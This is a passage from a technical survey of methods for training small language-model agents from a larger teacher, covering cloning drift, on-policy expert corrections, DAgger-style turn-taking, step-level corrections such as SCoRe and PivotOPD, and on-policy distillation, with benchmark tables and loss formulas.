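Lauffer and colleagues measured how far cloned students stray from their teacher. The teacher was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the students had 7 and 32 billion parameters. Each model attempted ten software repairs 50 times. At every turn, another model converted the history so far into a list of 4,096 numbers, and the researchers fitted a Gaussian distribution to each model's lists. They then calculated the Fréchet distance between student and teacher, which in its squared form is

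$$d^2=\lVert\mu_S-\mu_T\rVert^2+\mathrm{tr}\left(\Sigma_S+\Sigma_T-2(\Sigma_S\Sigma_T)^{1/2}\right)$$

Here $\mu$ is the average of a model's lists and $\Sigma$ describes how they vary. The distance is zero if the two fitted distributions are identical.

The distance dipped slightly until about turn 10, rose sharply until turn 30, and then rose more slowly. Distances within the teacher's own attempts stayed low, so the increase didn't come only from attempts naturally spreading out. According to Lauffer, the two students drifted about equally far, so using a larger student didn't noticeably reduce the problem.

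This is good evidence that cloned agents end up in situations their training data doesn't cover well. But a student that finds a different, equally good way to fix a bug also drifts, so drift isn't necessarily error. And since the history keeps everything, a difference at turn 12 still adds to the distance at turn 40.

### Handing over partway through

Lauffer and colleagues propose on-policy expert corrections, in which the student starts a task and the teacher finishes it:

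1. The student begins a repair, and the software picks a random turn, up to turn 30, for the handover.
2. At that turn, the software converts the history to the teacher's format and the teacher takes over. Nothing tells the teacher that another model wrote the earlier turns.
3. The developer keeps the attempt only if the patch passes all the unit tests, and discards it if the student finished before the handover.
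4. The developer also discards attempts with the same action three times in a row, or with 20 or more file-reading commands in a row.
5. The student trains on the teacher's turns only. Its own turns stay in the context but don't count towards the loss.

The yamllint transcript comes from this data. After the student's 29 turns, the teacher reads the rest of the file the student had been reading and works out that the program accepts the list of files to skip only as a single string. It writes a short script to reproduce the error, changes the code in two places, and keeps testing until the patch works. Training on this transcript gives the student an example of what to do after a long, fruitless search.

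The 32B student had already learned from 2,000 of the teacher's trajectories. The table gives its results on the 500 issues of SWE-bench Verified after further training.

| Further training | Issues fixed (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 31.2 |
| 3,000 demonstrations | 36.0 |
| 961 corrections and 961 demonstrations | 39.0 |
| 961 corrections and 2,000 demonstrations | 40.0 |
| As above, but also training on the student's turns | 31.8 |
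| As above, but without the repetition filter | 36.4 |

The last two rows each change one thing about the 40.0 percent recipe. With nearly the same number of trajectories, the student fixed 20 more issues when corrections replaced a third of the demonstrations. That gain could be partly luck, since the difference between two independent scores of this kind has a standard error of about three points. But training on 961 corrections and 961 demonstrations also led to 23 more fixed issues than training on 2,000 demonstrations, and corrections worked better than demonstrations for a 7B student with a different teacher.

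Lauffer and colleagues found that mixing the two kinds of data worked better than using either alone. One likely reason is that the corrections contain few examples of how to begin, because the student usually takes the opening turns and isn't trained on them.

Training on the student's own turns removed almost all the benefit for the 32B student but made no difference for the 7B one. Training only on the student's own successful attempts was worse, severely lowering the 32B student's score and giving the 7B student little or no improvement, even though every attempt had passed the unit tests and the repetition filter. As in Cao and colleagues' experiment, training may have reinforced pointless steps in successful attempts.

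The repetition filter removed only 45 of the 32B student's corrected attempts, or 3.6 percent, but leaving them in lowered its score by 3.6 points. For the 7B student, leaving repetitive attempts in lowered the score on SWE-bench Lite, another set of issues, from 17 to 11 percent, below the 13.3 percent it scored before this training. This much harm is surprising, because the student's turns don't count towards the loss. Perhaps the teacher sometimes continues a loop it has inherited. In the yamllint attempt, the teacher's first two actions both read the same file again.

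If applied literally, the filter would also remove that attempt, because the student and teacher together read files more than 20 times in a row. The filter removes bad examples but may also discard some of the situations where the student most needs correcting.

Lauffer and colleagues also compared early handovers with later ones, using the same amount of data for each. The student fixed 31.0 percent of issues after training on handovers from turns 0 to 6, 32.4 percent for turns 7 to 15, and 32.6 percent for turns 16 to 30. This fits the idea that corrections are more useful after the student has drifted, but the highest and lowest results differ by only eight issues.

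The higher scores don't seem to come from escaping loops. GPT-5 classified the failed attempts, and among those that submitted no patch, loops accounted for 58.0 percent before the further training, 50.0 percent after 3,000 demonstrations, and 53.7 percent with the best mixture. Both trained students failed to submit a patch about equally often, so corrections didn't reduce loops any more than demonstrations did.

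### Taking turns with the teacher

Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, used a method closer to the original DAgger. They trained Qwen3 students with 4 and 8 billion parameters to repair software. The teacher was a 30-billion-parameter coding model from the same family. In their DAgger-style version, a random draw before every turn decides whether the student or the teacher acts. In a second version, control switches only once, as in on-policy expert corrections. In both, the teacher supplies an action for every situation, including those where the student acted, and the student learns to imitate all these actions.

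The table gives the share of issues fixed on the 466 tasks from SWE-bench Verified that the researchers could run.

| Training | 4B student (%) | 8B student (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.2 | 7.7 |
| Reinforcement learning | 11.6 | 8.2 |
| Cloning | 22.9 | 23.4 |
| On-policy distillation | 23.4 | 26.2 |
| One handover to the teacher | 24.5 | 27.3 |
| Taking turns | 27.3 | 29.8 |

The 4B student fixed about 20 more issues when trained by taking turns with the teacher than when trained by cloning, and the 8B student fixed about 30 more. Cloning had already provided most of the improvement over the untrained models.

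The DAgger-style version doesn't meet the conditions of the DAgger guarantee. The teacher takes every turn in the first round, 80 percent in the second, and 60 percent in each of the last three. Even at 60 percent, the chance that the student takes five given turns in a row is only about 1 percent. The student therefore has few opportunities to get into anything like a 29-turn loop, and mostly learns how to continue after isolated mistakes.

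The comparison with cloning isn't entirely even either, because the cloned students learned from 684 successful trajectories and the DAgger-style students from up to 2,560 attempts. The second set was larger because Li and colleagues kept any attempt that produced a valid patch, whether or not it fixed the issue. When they compared the 4B students at matched amounts of data on 100 of the tasks, the cloned student peaked at 20 percent and fell to 19 with more data, while the DAgger-style one reached 26. This suggests that the amount of data isn't the whole explanation, although six tasks is a small margin.

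Another measurement relates more directly to covariate shift. Li and colleagues had the 4B students attempt 100 tasks and compared their next-token probabilities with the teacher's in the situations they reached. During cloning, the divergence fell from about 0.27 to 0.10, then rose to about 0.126. With DAgger-style training, it stayed near 0.10. Cloning past the low point apparently made the students less like the teacher in the situations they reached themselves, which is the risk the theory describes.

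All these scores are far below those of current frontier models. Other ways of training small models have reached similar scores. In *MobileLLM-R2*, Zhao, Chang and colleagues (2026) report 30.9 percent for a model with 2.5 billion parameters. Their training also has the teacher finish attempts from situations the student reached, but they redesigned the pretraining data too. They argue that later training mostly sharpens what the pretrained model can already do, so a student may need good pretraining before corrections can help it much.

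### Why loops seem to double after cloning

Li and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7 assign one main cause to each failure. The 4B student failed to submit a patch on 47.9 percent of tasks before training and 2.4 percent after cloning. The share of these failures attributed to loops rose from 16.0 to 30.5 percent, but loops without a patch fell from about 7.7 percent of all tasks to 0.7 percent. The larger share is therefore not strong evidence that imitation causes repetition.

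The table converts the main categories to percentages of all tasks. The first column adds up to slightly more than 100 because the published shares do.

| Outcome | Untrained | Cloned | Taking turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed the issue | 11.2 | 22.9 | 27.3 |
| Submitted a wrong solution | 30.4 | 41.7 | 45.5 |
| Changed the wrong file | 8.6 | 17.8 | 13.9 |
| Submitted code with syntax or runtime errors | 2.7 | 15.2 | 11.2 |
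| No patch, stuck in a loop | 7.7 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| No patch, other reasons | 40.2 | 1.7 | 1.6 |

The 0.7 percent is approximate. Since 2.4 percent of 466 tasks is about 11 attempts, each attempt should make up about 9 percent of them, yet the published breakdown includes a category with a share of 0.5 percent. Either some of the shares are wrong or they refer to a larger set of attempts. But if the submission rates are right, loops would affect only 2.4 percent of tasks even if all 11 attempts had them, far below 7.7 percent.

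Cloning may have reduced the visible loops without teaching the student to escape them. A student that learns to always submit something could loop for a while and then submit a bad patch, which the judge would count as a wrong solution rather than a loop.

Cloning left very few loops without a patch, so taking turns can't have gained much over it by preventing them. Taking turns did lead to fewer changes to the wrong file and fewer patches with broken code, but the student could just as easily have achieved this by making fewer mistakes as by repairing more of them.

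### Better repairs from the same first drafts

An experiment on hardware testing separates recovery from prevention more clearly. Before a chip goes into production, engineers simulate its design with a testbench, a program that exercises the design. Coverage measures how much of the design the testbench exercises. In *LLM4Cov*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a 4B student to write testbenches and improve them using the simulator's reports.

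The researchers first trained the student on drafts and repairs written by a 30B teacher. Next, the student wrote several drafts for each design, and the teacher repaired mainly the ones with the lowest coverage. They kept the repair that improved coverage most. Finally, the student repaired its own drafts, and the researchers applied the same selection.

The table gives the percentage of attempts that reached the required coverage on 83 designs. The last column estimates the share of failed first drafts that the model fixed within three rounds of repair, assuming that no passing draft later fell below the required coverage.

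| Model | First draft passed | Passed after three repairs | Failed drafts rescued |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained student | 13.7 | 28.4 | 17 |
| After the teacher's drafts and repairs | 45.5 | 60.2 | 27 |
| After the teacher's repairs of student drafts | 48.7 | 67.0 | 36 |
| After the student's own repairs | 48.2 | 69.2 | 41 |
| Teacher | 29.6 | 63.9 | 49 |

Imitating the teacher greatly improved first drafts. The two later stages barely changed them, but the share of failed drafts that the student fixed rose from about a quarter to about two fifths. Because the first-draft scores are so similar, the increase is unlikely to come from easier failures. This is some of the best evidence that training on a student's own mistakes improves recovery. It also counts against the idea that imitation destroys recovery, since the student fixed more of its failed drafts after the imitation stage than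 before training.

The later stages also gave the student more training, which might have helped by itself. Zhang and colleagues controlled for this by keeping data and simulator time equal, and the student still learned more when the teacher repaired the student's drafts than when the teacher repaired its own.

The student's own repairs became about as useful as the teacher's once the student had nearly caught up, whereas the coding agents got worse after training on their own successes. This may be because Zhang and colleagues selected single repairs that clearly improved a bad draft, while a successful coding attempt can include dozens of useless turns. The testbench agent also sees only its latest draft and the simulator's report, so it has no long history of earlier errors to copy. The result may therefore not carry over to an 80-turn software repair.

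### What the teacher's help costs

Corrections can be expensive because the teacher has to read the student's history before it writes anything. *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* (2026) estimates the cost of a hosted teacher as

$$C=p_{\text{in}}(N_{\text{in}}-N_{\text{cache}})+p_{\text{cache}}N_{\text{cache}}+p_{\text{out}}N_{\text{out}}$$

where each $N$ is a number of tokens and each $p$ is a price per token. Cached tokens are ones the provider has already processed in the previous call, and they cost about a tenth as much as new input. Output costs four or five times as much as new input.

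Suppose the student's history has 30,000 tokens, and each further turn adds 300 tokens from the teacher and 700 from the environment. If a new input token costs 1 unit and an output token costs 5, a single teacher turn costs 31,500 units, nearly all of it for reading the history. The next two turns cost about 5,500 each, so three consecutive turns cost about 42,600. One teacher turn in each of three different attempts would cost 94,500.

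Letting the teacher continue to the end also has drawbacks. The later turns happen in situations the teacher created, which the student is less likely to reach, and the developer pays for attempts that fail the tests. On one harder set of problems, only 12 percent of Lauffer and colleagues' corrected attempts succeeded, so they discarded most of the teacher's work.

*A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* finds that a few teacher turns are often enough. On HotpotQA, the benefit levelled off after two or three turns, and on ALFWorld, five turns worked better than one. Short teacher continuations beat the best cloned student while costing 20 percent less on HotpotQA and 83 percent less on a set of command-line tasks. These savings didn't depend on checking whether the teacher eventually succeeded.

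Developers can also save money by choosing when the teacher steps in. In *OpenMobile* (2026), which trains agents to operate phones, the teacher takes over only when a monitor detects that the student has gone off course. *UOPD* (2026) looks for steps where the teacher gives the student's action a low probability. Replacing the action at one of these steps increased success and reduced backtracking more than replacing an action at random. According to *When and What to Teach* (2026), earlier versions of DAgger limited their queries in similar ways, but it also matters whether the teacher can solve the problem. Its method estimates this from past results before asking for help.

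A simpler approach is to call the teacher only for tasks the student has failed. On HotpotQA, this cut teacher costs by 30 percent, with about the same accuracy as having the teacher continue successful attempts too. The teacher takes over at a random point in the failed attempt, which may be before the mistake that caused the failure or long after it.

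## Correcting the step that went wrong

A teacher can keep the sound steps in a student's attempt and replace only the one that went wrong, instead of finishing the attempt for the student. Most of the training text is then the student's own, and the correction appears where the student needed it. But the training text no longer includes the mistake, so it is less clear that the student learns anything about recovery.

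### Replacing one step

Lyu and colleagues call their version of this idea SCoRe. The teacher is Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, and the students have 3 to 8 billion parameters. All of them act by writing short programs, which can also search the web. The first part of the training works like this:

1. The student clones about 4,100 teacher trajectories, so that it can get through a task at all.
2. The student attempts a new task from start to finish.
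3. The teacher reads the whole attempt alongside the correct answer. If the student got it wrong, the teacher finds the earliest wrong step and rewrites that step only.
4. The student carries on from the rewritten step. If it fails again, the teacher corrects the next error, and the developer gives up on the task after five tries.
5. The developer keeps a corrected attempt only if the student reaches the right answer, then fine-tunes the student on the attempts that remain.

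In one geometry problem, D lies on side BC of triangle ABC, the lengths BA, AD and DC are equal, and angle ACD is 22.5 degrees. The student must find angle ABC. It picks the wrong pair of equal angles in triangle ADC, and its program prints 135 degrees for angle CAD. The teacher replaces this step with one that prints 22.5, and the student works out the answer, 45 degrees, by itself.

Most tasks that needed help needed only one correction. That correction used an average of 811 tokens for maths and 1,260 for search, including the text the teacher read. A teacher uses many more tokens when it takes over a long software repair, mainly because the maths and search attempts are short by comparison.

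### Practising from just before the error

Fine-tuning on corrected attempts is still imitation, so Lyu and colleagues follow it with reinforcement learning. They use GRPO, which compares a group of attempts at the same task and favours those that score above the group's average. Ordinary GRPO starts every attempt from the question, but in SCoRe the student starts from the steps before its original error, which the corrected attempt has shown can lead to a right answer.

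If the final answer is right, the student gets the full reward. Otherwise, the reward depends on the step where it originally went wrong:

$$R=\begin{cases}0.5 & \text{if the new step matches the teacher's correction}\\ 0.1 & \text{if it is well formed and differs from both the correction and the old error}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

In the geometry problem, a student that prints 22.5 and then makes an arithmetic slip scores 0.5, while one that prints 135 again and finishes with a wrong answer scores 0. The comparison uses only the code and its output, so the student can write its own thoughts. For the tenth of training tasks that the student couldn't solve even with corrections, it has no correction to match.

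The table gives average scores in percent. The student is Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the eight maths and multi-step question benchmarks, and Qwen3-8B on the four "deep search" benchmarks, which need longer chains of tool use.

| Model | Maths and questions | Deep search |
|---|---|---|
| 72B teacher, prompted | 51.1 | 27.3 |
| Student, cloned | 43.0 | 22.8 |
| Student, cloned, then GRPO | 48.2 | 22.2 |
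| Student, trained on corrections | 46.1 | 25.4 |
| Student, corrections and reinforcement learning | 52.3 | 30.5 |

The 7B student therefore matched its teacher on eight of the twelve benchmarks. Its average is slightly higher, but the two averages are equal without OlymMath, a set of 200 Olympiad-level problems. The deep-search comparison somewhat favours the student, because the student there, Qwen3-8B, is from a newer generation than the teacher. Lyu and colleagues say the deep-search tasks were not in the training data, but they also list WebWalker, one of the four deep-search benchmarks, as a source of training questions.

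Corrections account for 3.1 points of the 7B student's 9.3-point gain over cloning, and reinforcement learning accounts for the other 6.2. Doubling the number of corrected attempts used for fine-tuning did not clearly help. Most of the GRPO scores for the 7B student come from another paper, so the best-controlled evidence for the new reinforcement learning is an experiment that removed one part at a time. Starting from the question rather than just before the error lowered the average from 52.3 to 48.4, and removing the partial rewards lowered it to 49.7. Without the two AIME competitions, which have 30 problems each, the differences shrink to 2.4 and 1.2 points.

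Lyu and colleagues also held out 200 tasks that the student had failed despite repeated corrections. Fine-tuning on other corrected attempts raised its score on these tasks from zero to 17.3 percent in maths and 20.4 percent in search, and reinforcement learning raised it further, to 24.3 and 26.3 percent. Some of this gain may be luck, because the student would solve a few of the tasks it had failed if it simply tried again. But when the researchers read 50 of the newly solved cases, they attributed only 12 percent to instability, such as a tool call that happened to have the right format this time.

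### What the linear bound assumes

Lyu and colleagues argue that correcting the first error stops mistakes from compounding. They give a bound under which the student's total cost exceeds the teacher's by at most

$$H\varepsilon$$

For a 30-step task and a 1 percent error rate, this allows 0.30 extra off-path steps, compared with 4.35 under the bound for cloning. As in the DAgger guarantee, however, $\varepsilon$ is the student's error rate in the situations it reaches on its own, so the theorem assumes the low error rate that training has to produce. Training on the corrected attempts may not produce it, because they contain none of the situations that follow an uncorrected mistake.

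The proof also assumes that mistakes do no lasting harm. It treats a student that agrees with the teacher at some step as no worse off, on average, than the teacher at that step. Suppose a student errs 1 percent of the time and can never undo an error, but once off the path does exactly what the teacher would do there. Its error rate never exceeds 1 percent, yet it spends about 3.97 of the 30 steps off the path, 13 times the bound of $H\varepsilon$. The DAgger guarantee, $uH\varepsilon$, holds in this case because it includes $u$, the lasting harm from a mistake. If the loss counts only wrong actions, not their consequences, $H\varepsilon$ does hold, but then it just adds up the error rates that the theorem assumed.

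The measured gains don't depend on the proof. They show that corrections worked better than cloning in these experiments, but they don't show that the student's errors have stopped compounding.

### Finding the error and checking the correction

When correcting a student's trace, the teacher may blame the wrong step, or find the faulty step but replace it with another bad one. Lyu and colleagues rely on the student's final answer to catch both errors. One of their examples shows how a questionable correction can pass this check. The student has to name the award earned by the performer of "Smoke on the Water", and the expected answer is the Rock and Roll Hall of Fame. The student finds that members of Deep Purple won an Ivor Novello Award and answers with that.

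The student's answer is defensible because the question is ambiguous. The teacher, which has seen the expected answer, replaces the last step with a thought that names the Hall of Fame, followed by a search to confirm it. Nothing the student had read pointed to the Hall of Fame, but the student then gives the expected answer, so the correction passes. Training on this attempt encourages the student to name an answer from memory and then search for confirmation, much like the habit that leads a small agent to guess "High Plains".

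*SteerDistill* checks the corrected step itself. Its students are quantized models, whose weights developers have rounded to a few bits each so that they need fewer resources to run, and the teacher is the same model before rounding. The software compares a student's failed attempt with the teacher's successful one and finds the first turn where the student changes the environment differently. It then restores the environment to its state before that turn. The teacher gives guidance by explaining what the student overlooked, and the student writes the new turn itself, trying up to four times until the result of its action matches the teacher's. Four tries produced a correct action at 82.3 percent of these turns with guidance, compared with 9.6 percent without it.

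The table shows how changing one part of the method affected Qwen3-8B's score on BFCL V4, a test of tool use.

| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| Full method | 46.84 |
| Keep corrections only if the whole task then succeeds | 46.30 |
| Teacher writes the new turn | 45.06 |
| Intervene at the first action that differs, whatever its effect | 45.01 |
| Student retries without guidance | 44.46 |
| Intervene at a random turn | 43.52 |
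| Keep corrections without checking them | 42.18 |

Training on the student's attempts without corrections gave 44.43, so unchecked corrections were worse than none. Keeping corrections only when the whole task succeeded did slightly worse than checking the step alone, presumably because it discards good corrections when the student fails later for another reason. The student also learned more from revising its own turn than from a turn the teacher wrote, even though student and teacher started as the same model.

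Across five benchmarks, the full method brought the quantized Qwen3-8B to 53.18 percent, compared with 53.54 before quantization and 51.00 for the best other method. Since the teacher is no larger than the student, this doesn't show that the method can bridge a large gap in ability. The method also needs an environment that the software can restore and a successful teacher attempt for comparison.

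Some failures have no single wrong step. In the yamllint transcript, reading fifty lines of a file is sensible the first time and a waste of time by the tenth, but no one turn marks the change. He and colleagues measured how common such failures are in ALFWorld, where a planning program can calculate the shortest route to finishing a task from any situation. They call an action a pivotal mistake if it makes that route longer or makes the task impossible. Three untrained Qwen3 models, the largest with 235 billion parameters, failed 262 attempts, and 107 of these contained no pivotal mistake. An agent that keeps looking around the same room never gets further from its goal, but it still runs out of time.

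### When one step is not enough

A minimal correction also assumes that the student's general approach is sound. *Failure Profiling and Reachable Trajectory Selection for Reasoning Distillation* tests this on maths problems that a model answers in one go. The student first answers each problem five times, and the developer sorts the problems it gets wrong into three groups:

- If only one or two answers are wrong, the errors are sporadic, and the teacher changes as little as possible.
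- If at least three are wrong and nearly all of those agree, the student is stuck on a misconception. The teacher then attacks it from several angles, for example with a different method.
- If at least three are wrong and they vary, the student has no stable approach, so the teacher writes a structured solution.

The teacher writes five candidate corrections for each problem, and the developer discards any with a wrong final answer. From the rest, the developer picks the one whose opening the student would be most likely to write itself. The score is the average log-probability of the $n$ tokens in the first eight sentences after the error:

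$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p_\theta(c_i\mid x,\,y,\,c_{<i})$$

Here $x$ is the problem, $y$ is the sound part of the student's attempt, and $c_i$ is the $i$-th token of the correction. Scoring only the opening makes sense because later sentences are easier to predict once the student is back on a good path, so including them would hide the differences between candidates.

The next table gives the average accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B on five sets of maths problems after training on one solution per problem.

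| Training solutions | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Minimal corrections for every kind of error | 72.9 |
| The teacher's own solutions | 75.9 |
| Tailored corrections, chosen at random | 76.6 |
| Tailored corrections, scored over their full length | 77.3 |
| Tailored corrections, scored over the opening | 79.0 |

Minimal corrections did three points worse than ordinary teacher solutions, even though the developer had chosen the candidates whose openings the student could most easily have written. Such a correction is of little use if it patches a misguided method. This selection did help once the corrections suited the type of error, adding 2.4 points over a random choice for this student and 1.0 for DeepSeek-Math-7B.

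This doesn't directly contradict Lyu and colleagues' results. In SCoRe, the student has to finish the problem itself, which filters out many corrections that don't address the real difficulty. Here the teacher writes everything after the error, so even a poor correction leads to the right answer.

Locating the error precisely mattered less. The teacher found the first error in 88 percent of the 50 corrections checked. Deliberately shifting the boundary in 12 percent of the relevant problems lowered DeepSeek-Math-7B's average only from 80.0 to 79.7 percent.

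### Repairing the record or teaching recovery

Correction removes the student's wrong step and everything that followed from it. Lyu and colleagues also instruct the teacher not to write as though it were correcting a mistake. The finished attempt therefore reads as if nothing had gone wrong, and fine-tuning on it teaches the student to prevent mistakes.

In the geometry problem, the student's error leads to a contradiction. If angle ADC were 22.5 degrees, angles ADB and ABD would both be 157.5, but a triangle can't have two angles that large. A student that had learned to recover would detect this and recheck triangle ADC. The corrected attempt contains no contradiction to detect. The reinforcement learning stage may still teach some recovery, since the student can make new mistakes there and gets the full reward if it overcomes them, but Lyu and colleagues didn't measure this.

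Correcting an attempt can even remove a recovery that worked. In one of *SteerDistill*'s training examples, the student has to copy a sentence into a file that doesn't exist yet. It tries to write, gets an error, creates the file, and writes again, but copies only a fragment of the sentence. In the corrected attempt, the student creates the file first and then copies the whole sentence. The new attempt is better, but it no longer shows how to respond to the error message. The trained student could still recover from a missing file in another task, perhaps because it already had that skill before training.

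Another option is to leave the mistake in place and train on the teacher's response to it. Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues studied self-correction for single answers in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (2024). As *Failure Profiling and Reachable Trajectory Selection for Reasoning Distillation* recounts, they found that fine-tuning on ready-made corrections failed because of a distribution mismatch. Training changes the student's mistakes, so a fixed set of corrections no longer matches them. Their method, an earlier and unrelated one also called SCoRe, instead used reinforcement learning on the model's own successive attempts. For agents, this suggests collecting new mistakes throughout training.

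### Training prevention and recovery separately

He and colleagues designed PivotOPD to teach both skills. They first tested how much each could help an untrained Qwen3-8B in ALFWorld. They took 72 failed attempts that contained a pivotal mistake and replayed them with different kinds of help from the planning program. Without help, the model succeeded in 8 percent of the replays. Replacing the first pivotal mistake with the right action raised this to 59 percent. Leaving the mistake in place and supplying the right actions for the next two turns raised it to 58 percent. So in this game, helping the student recover soon after a mistake improved its success rate about as much as preventing the mistake.

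Most environments have no such planning program, so PivotOPD relies on a teacher model during training:

1. The student makes eight attempts at each task, which also provide rewards for ordinary reinforcement learning.
2. The teacher reads each attempt and its outcome. It picks up to five turns where the student may have gone wrong, or two for search questions, and names a better action for each. If the student's action differs, the turn counts as pivotal.
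3. For prevention, the student trains to move away from its mistake and towards the better action.
4. For recovery, the mistake stays in the history. The teacher names a good next action from there, and the student trains to take it. On ALFWorld, this covers two turns after each mistake, and on the other benchmarks one.

The teacher supplies only actions. To turn an action into a full response, the software gives it as a hint to a frozen copy of the student and tells the copy to reason towards that action in its own way, so the reasoning stays in the student's style. The student then learns from the copy's response without seeing the hint, and the software discards recovery responses that mention the hint. Suppose the task is to heat an egg and the student has picked up a tomato. For prevention, the hint at the turn when it picked up the tomato would be to take the egg instead. For recovery,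 the hint after that turn would be to put the tomato down.

The two kinds of training use the Kullback-Leibler divergence in opposite directions:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{prevent}}=D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_\theta(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,p_{\text{hint}}(\cdot\mid s)\big),\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{recover}}=D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_{\text{hint}}(\cdot\mid s')\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot\mid s')\big)$$

Here $s$ is the situation before the mistake, $s'$ is a situation after it, and $p_{\text{hint}}$ gives the hinted copy's probabilities. The prevention loss averages over what the student writes, so it works well for making a frequent mistake rarer but does little for an action the student almost never tries. If the student would put the tomato down once in a thousand tries, eight attempts have less than a 1 percent chance of including that action. The recovery loss averages over what the hinted copy writes, so the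 student sees the right action no matter how unlikely the student was to choose it. Using the prevention direction for recovery as well lowered a 1.7B student's ALFWorld success rate from 73.7 to 64.5 percent.

The teacher's choice of turns is imperfect but useful. In 78 percent of failed ALFWorld attempts, averaged over two teachers, at least one turn the teacher chose as pivotal fell within one turn of the first real pivotal mistake. Choosing the same number of turns at random would do this about 31 percent of the time.

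This table compares PivotOPD with reinforcement learning alone and with the best of 13 other training methods on each benchmark. WebShop is a simulated online shop, and the search column averages results across seven sets of questions. All figures are percentages.

| Student and training | ALFWorld | WebShop | Search questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B, untrained | 12.4 | 4.6 | 25.6 |
| 1.7B, GRPO | 42.7 | 57.0 | 37.7 |
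| 1.7B, best other method | 68.2 | 68.0 | 38.6 |
| 1.7B, PivotOPD | 73.7 | 76.6 | 44.5 |
| 8B, untrained | 21.3 | 7.0 | 18.4 |
| 8B, GRPO | 35.3 | 75.0 | 37.5 |
| 8B, best other method | 90.8 | 79.7 | 45.6 |
| 8B, PivotOPD | 93.0 | 81.9 | 47.4 |

PivotOPD did best in every column, and its lead was larger with the smaller student. None of the 13 other methods simply clones teacher trajectories, so the results don't show how much PivotOPD would improve on cloning.

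The direct test of recovery is more informative. He and colleagues placed each version of the 8B student just after the same 72 pivotal mistakes and let it continue alone eight times from each one.

| Training | Attempts rescued (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 8.3 |
| On-policy distillation | 20.3 |
| PivotOPD, prevention only | 45.8 |
| PivotOPD, prevention and recovery | 72.7 |

The full method improved the rescue rate for 60 of the 72 mistakes and lowered it for none. This is the clearest evidence so far that a small agent can learn to recover if its training includes the situations that follow its own mistakes.

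Training for prevention alone also improved recovery a great deal, probably in part because PivotOPD leaves earlier mistakes in the history. If the student goes wrong at turns 5 and 9, it learns the correction at turn 9 with the turn 5 error still in the history. In SCoRe, the teacher would have erased that error first. The reinforcement learning used in both versions also rewards any recovery the student happens to find.

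Better recovery doesn't always raise the success rate by much. For the 1.7B student, adding recovery training to prevention raised success on the ALFWorld test tasks only from 72.5 to 73.7 percent, although the prevention-only version used a much stronger prevention signal to compensate. On WebShop's validation tasks, where the score gives partial credit, recovery training raised the best score by 21.5 points.

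He and colleagues also tried PivotOPD on software repair, with a student and teacher from the Nemotron family. The student's share of SWE-Bench Verified issues fixed rose 3.2 percentage points, compared with 0.2 for on-policy distillation alone. But this version had no recovery training. The teacher reviewed only the student's final action in one failed attempt per task, and the training target came from the teacher instead of a hinted copy of the student. The gain supports correcting a decisive step, but it doesn't show whether teaching recovery helps in long repairs.

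Recovery training for one turn after each mistake, together with the hinted copy's scoring, adds about 12 percent to the time of a training step on ALFWorld. Adding a second turn nearly doubles the time, because the software has to replay the attempt in a fresh copy of the environment to reach that turn. A live website may not behave the same way twice, which would make the replay impossible. The agents in the three main benchmarks also read at most their last five turns, so they soon stop seeing an old mistake. A coding agent that keeps its whole history has to recover while still reading its failed attempts, and small models tend to copy what they have just read.

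## Letting the teacher grade the student's own output

In on-policy distillation, the student produces the whole attempt and the teacher grades it using its own token probabilities, without writing a correction. The student gets feedback on every token in the situations it reaches by itself, which seems to supply what imitation leaves out. The method has worked less well with agents than this suggests, partly because the teacher must judge each token as a continuation of whatever the student has already written.

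### How the grading works

Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023), in *On-policy Distillation of Language Models*, adapted the idea from methods such as DAgger. Training repeats four steps:

1. The student answers a question or attempts a task by itself.
2. The teacher reads the student's text and calculates, at every position, how likely it would have been to write each possible next token.
3. Training moves the student's probabilities at those positions towards the teacher's.
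4. The student, now slightly changed, writes new attempts.

A common form of the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{OPD}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim p_\theta}\left[\sum_{t} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_\theta(\cdot\mid s_t)\,\|\,p_T(\cdot\mid s_t)\big)\right]$$

Here $y$ is the text the student wrote for task $x$, $s_t$ is everything before token $t$, and $p_T$ gives the teacher's probabilities. This loss averages over the student's trajectories instead of the teacher's trajectories used in the cloning loss.

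Many developers use a cheaper version that looks only at the token the student actually wrote and gives it the score

$$A_t=\log p_T(y_t\mid s_t)-\log p_\theta(y_t\mid s_t)$$

Suppose the student gives the word "microwave" a probability of 60 percent and writes it. If the teacher gives it 5 percent, the score is −2.5 and training makes the word less likely. If the teacher gives it 90 percent, the score is +0.4 and training makes the word more likely.

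Agarwal and colleagues tested the method on students with 77 to 800 million parameters and a teacher with about 3 billion. The students improved 1.7 to 2.1 times as much as with standard distillation, depending on the task. In October 2025, Thinking Machines applied the method to Qwen3-8B-Base, which scored 60 percent on the 2024 AIME competition after fine-tuning on 400,000 prompts. About 150 steps of on-policy distillation raised the score to 70 percent. The company extrapolated that plain fine-tuning would have needed 2 million prompts and 9 to 30 times as much computation to reach 70 percent.

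Both groups started with a student already trained by ordinary fine-tuning. The teacher's grades help little when an attempt is hopeless from the first line.

### Forward and reverse divergence

The Kullback-Leibler divergence gives different results depending on which model comes first. For the options $c$ at one decision, the forward and reverse versions are

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_T\|p_\theta)=\sum_c p_T(c)\log\frac{p_T(c)}{p_\theta(c)},\qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_\theta\|p_T)=\sum_c p_\theta(c)\log\frac{p_\theta(c)}{p_T(c)}$$

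Suppose an agent's search has failed, and the agent can either reword the query or split the question into parts. The table gives both divergences, in nats, for two cases.

| Teacher (reword / split) | Student (reword / split) | Forward | Reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% / 50% | 99% / 1% | 1.61 | 0.64 |
| 99% / 1% | 50% / 50% | 0.64 | 1.61 |

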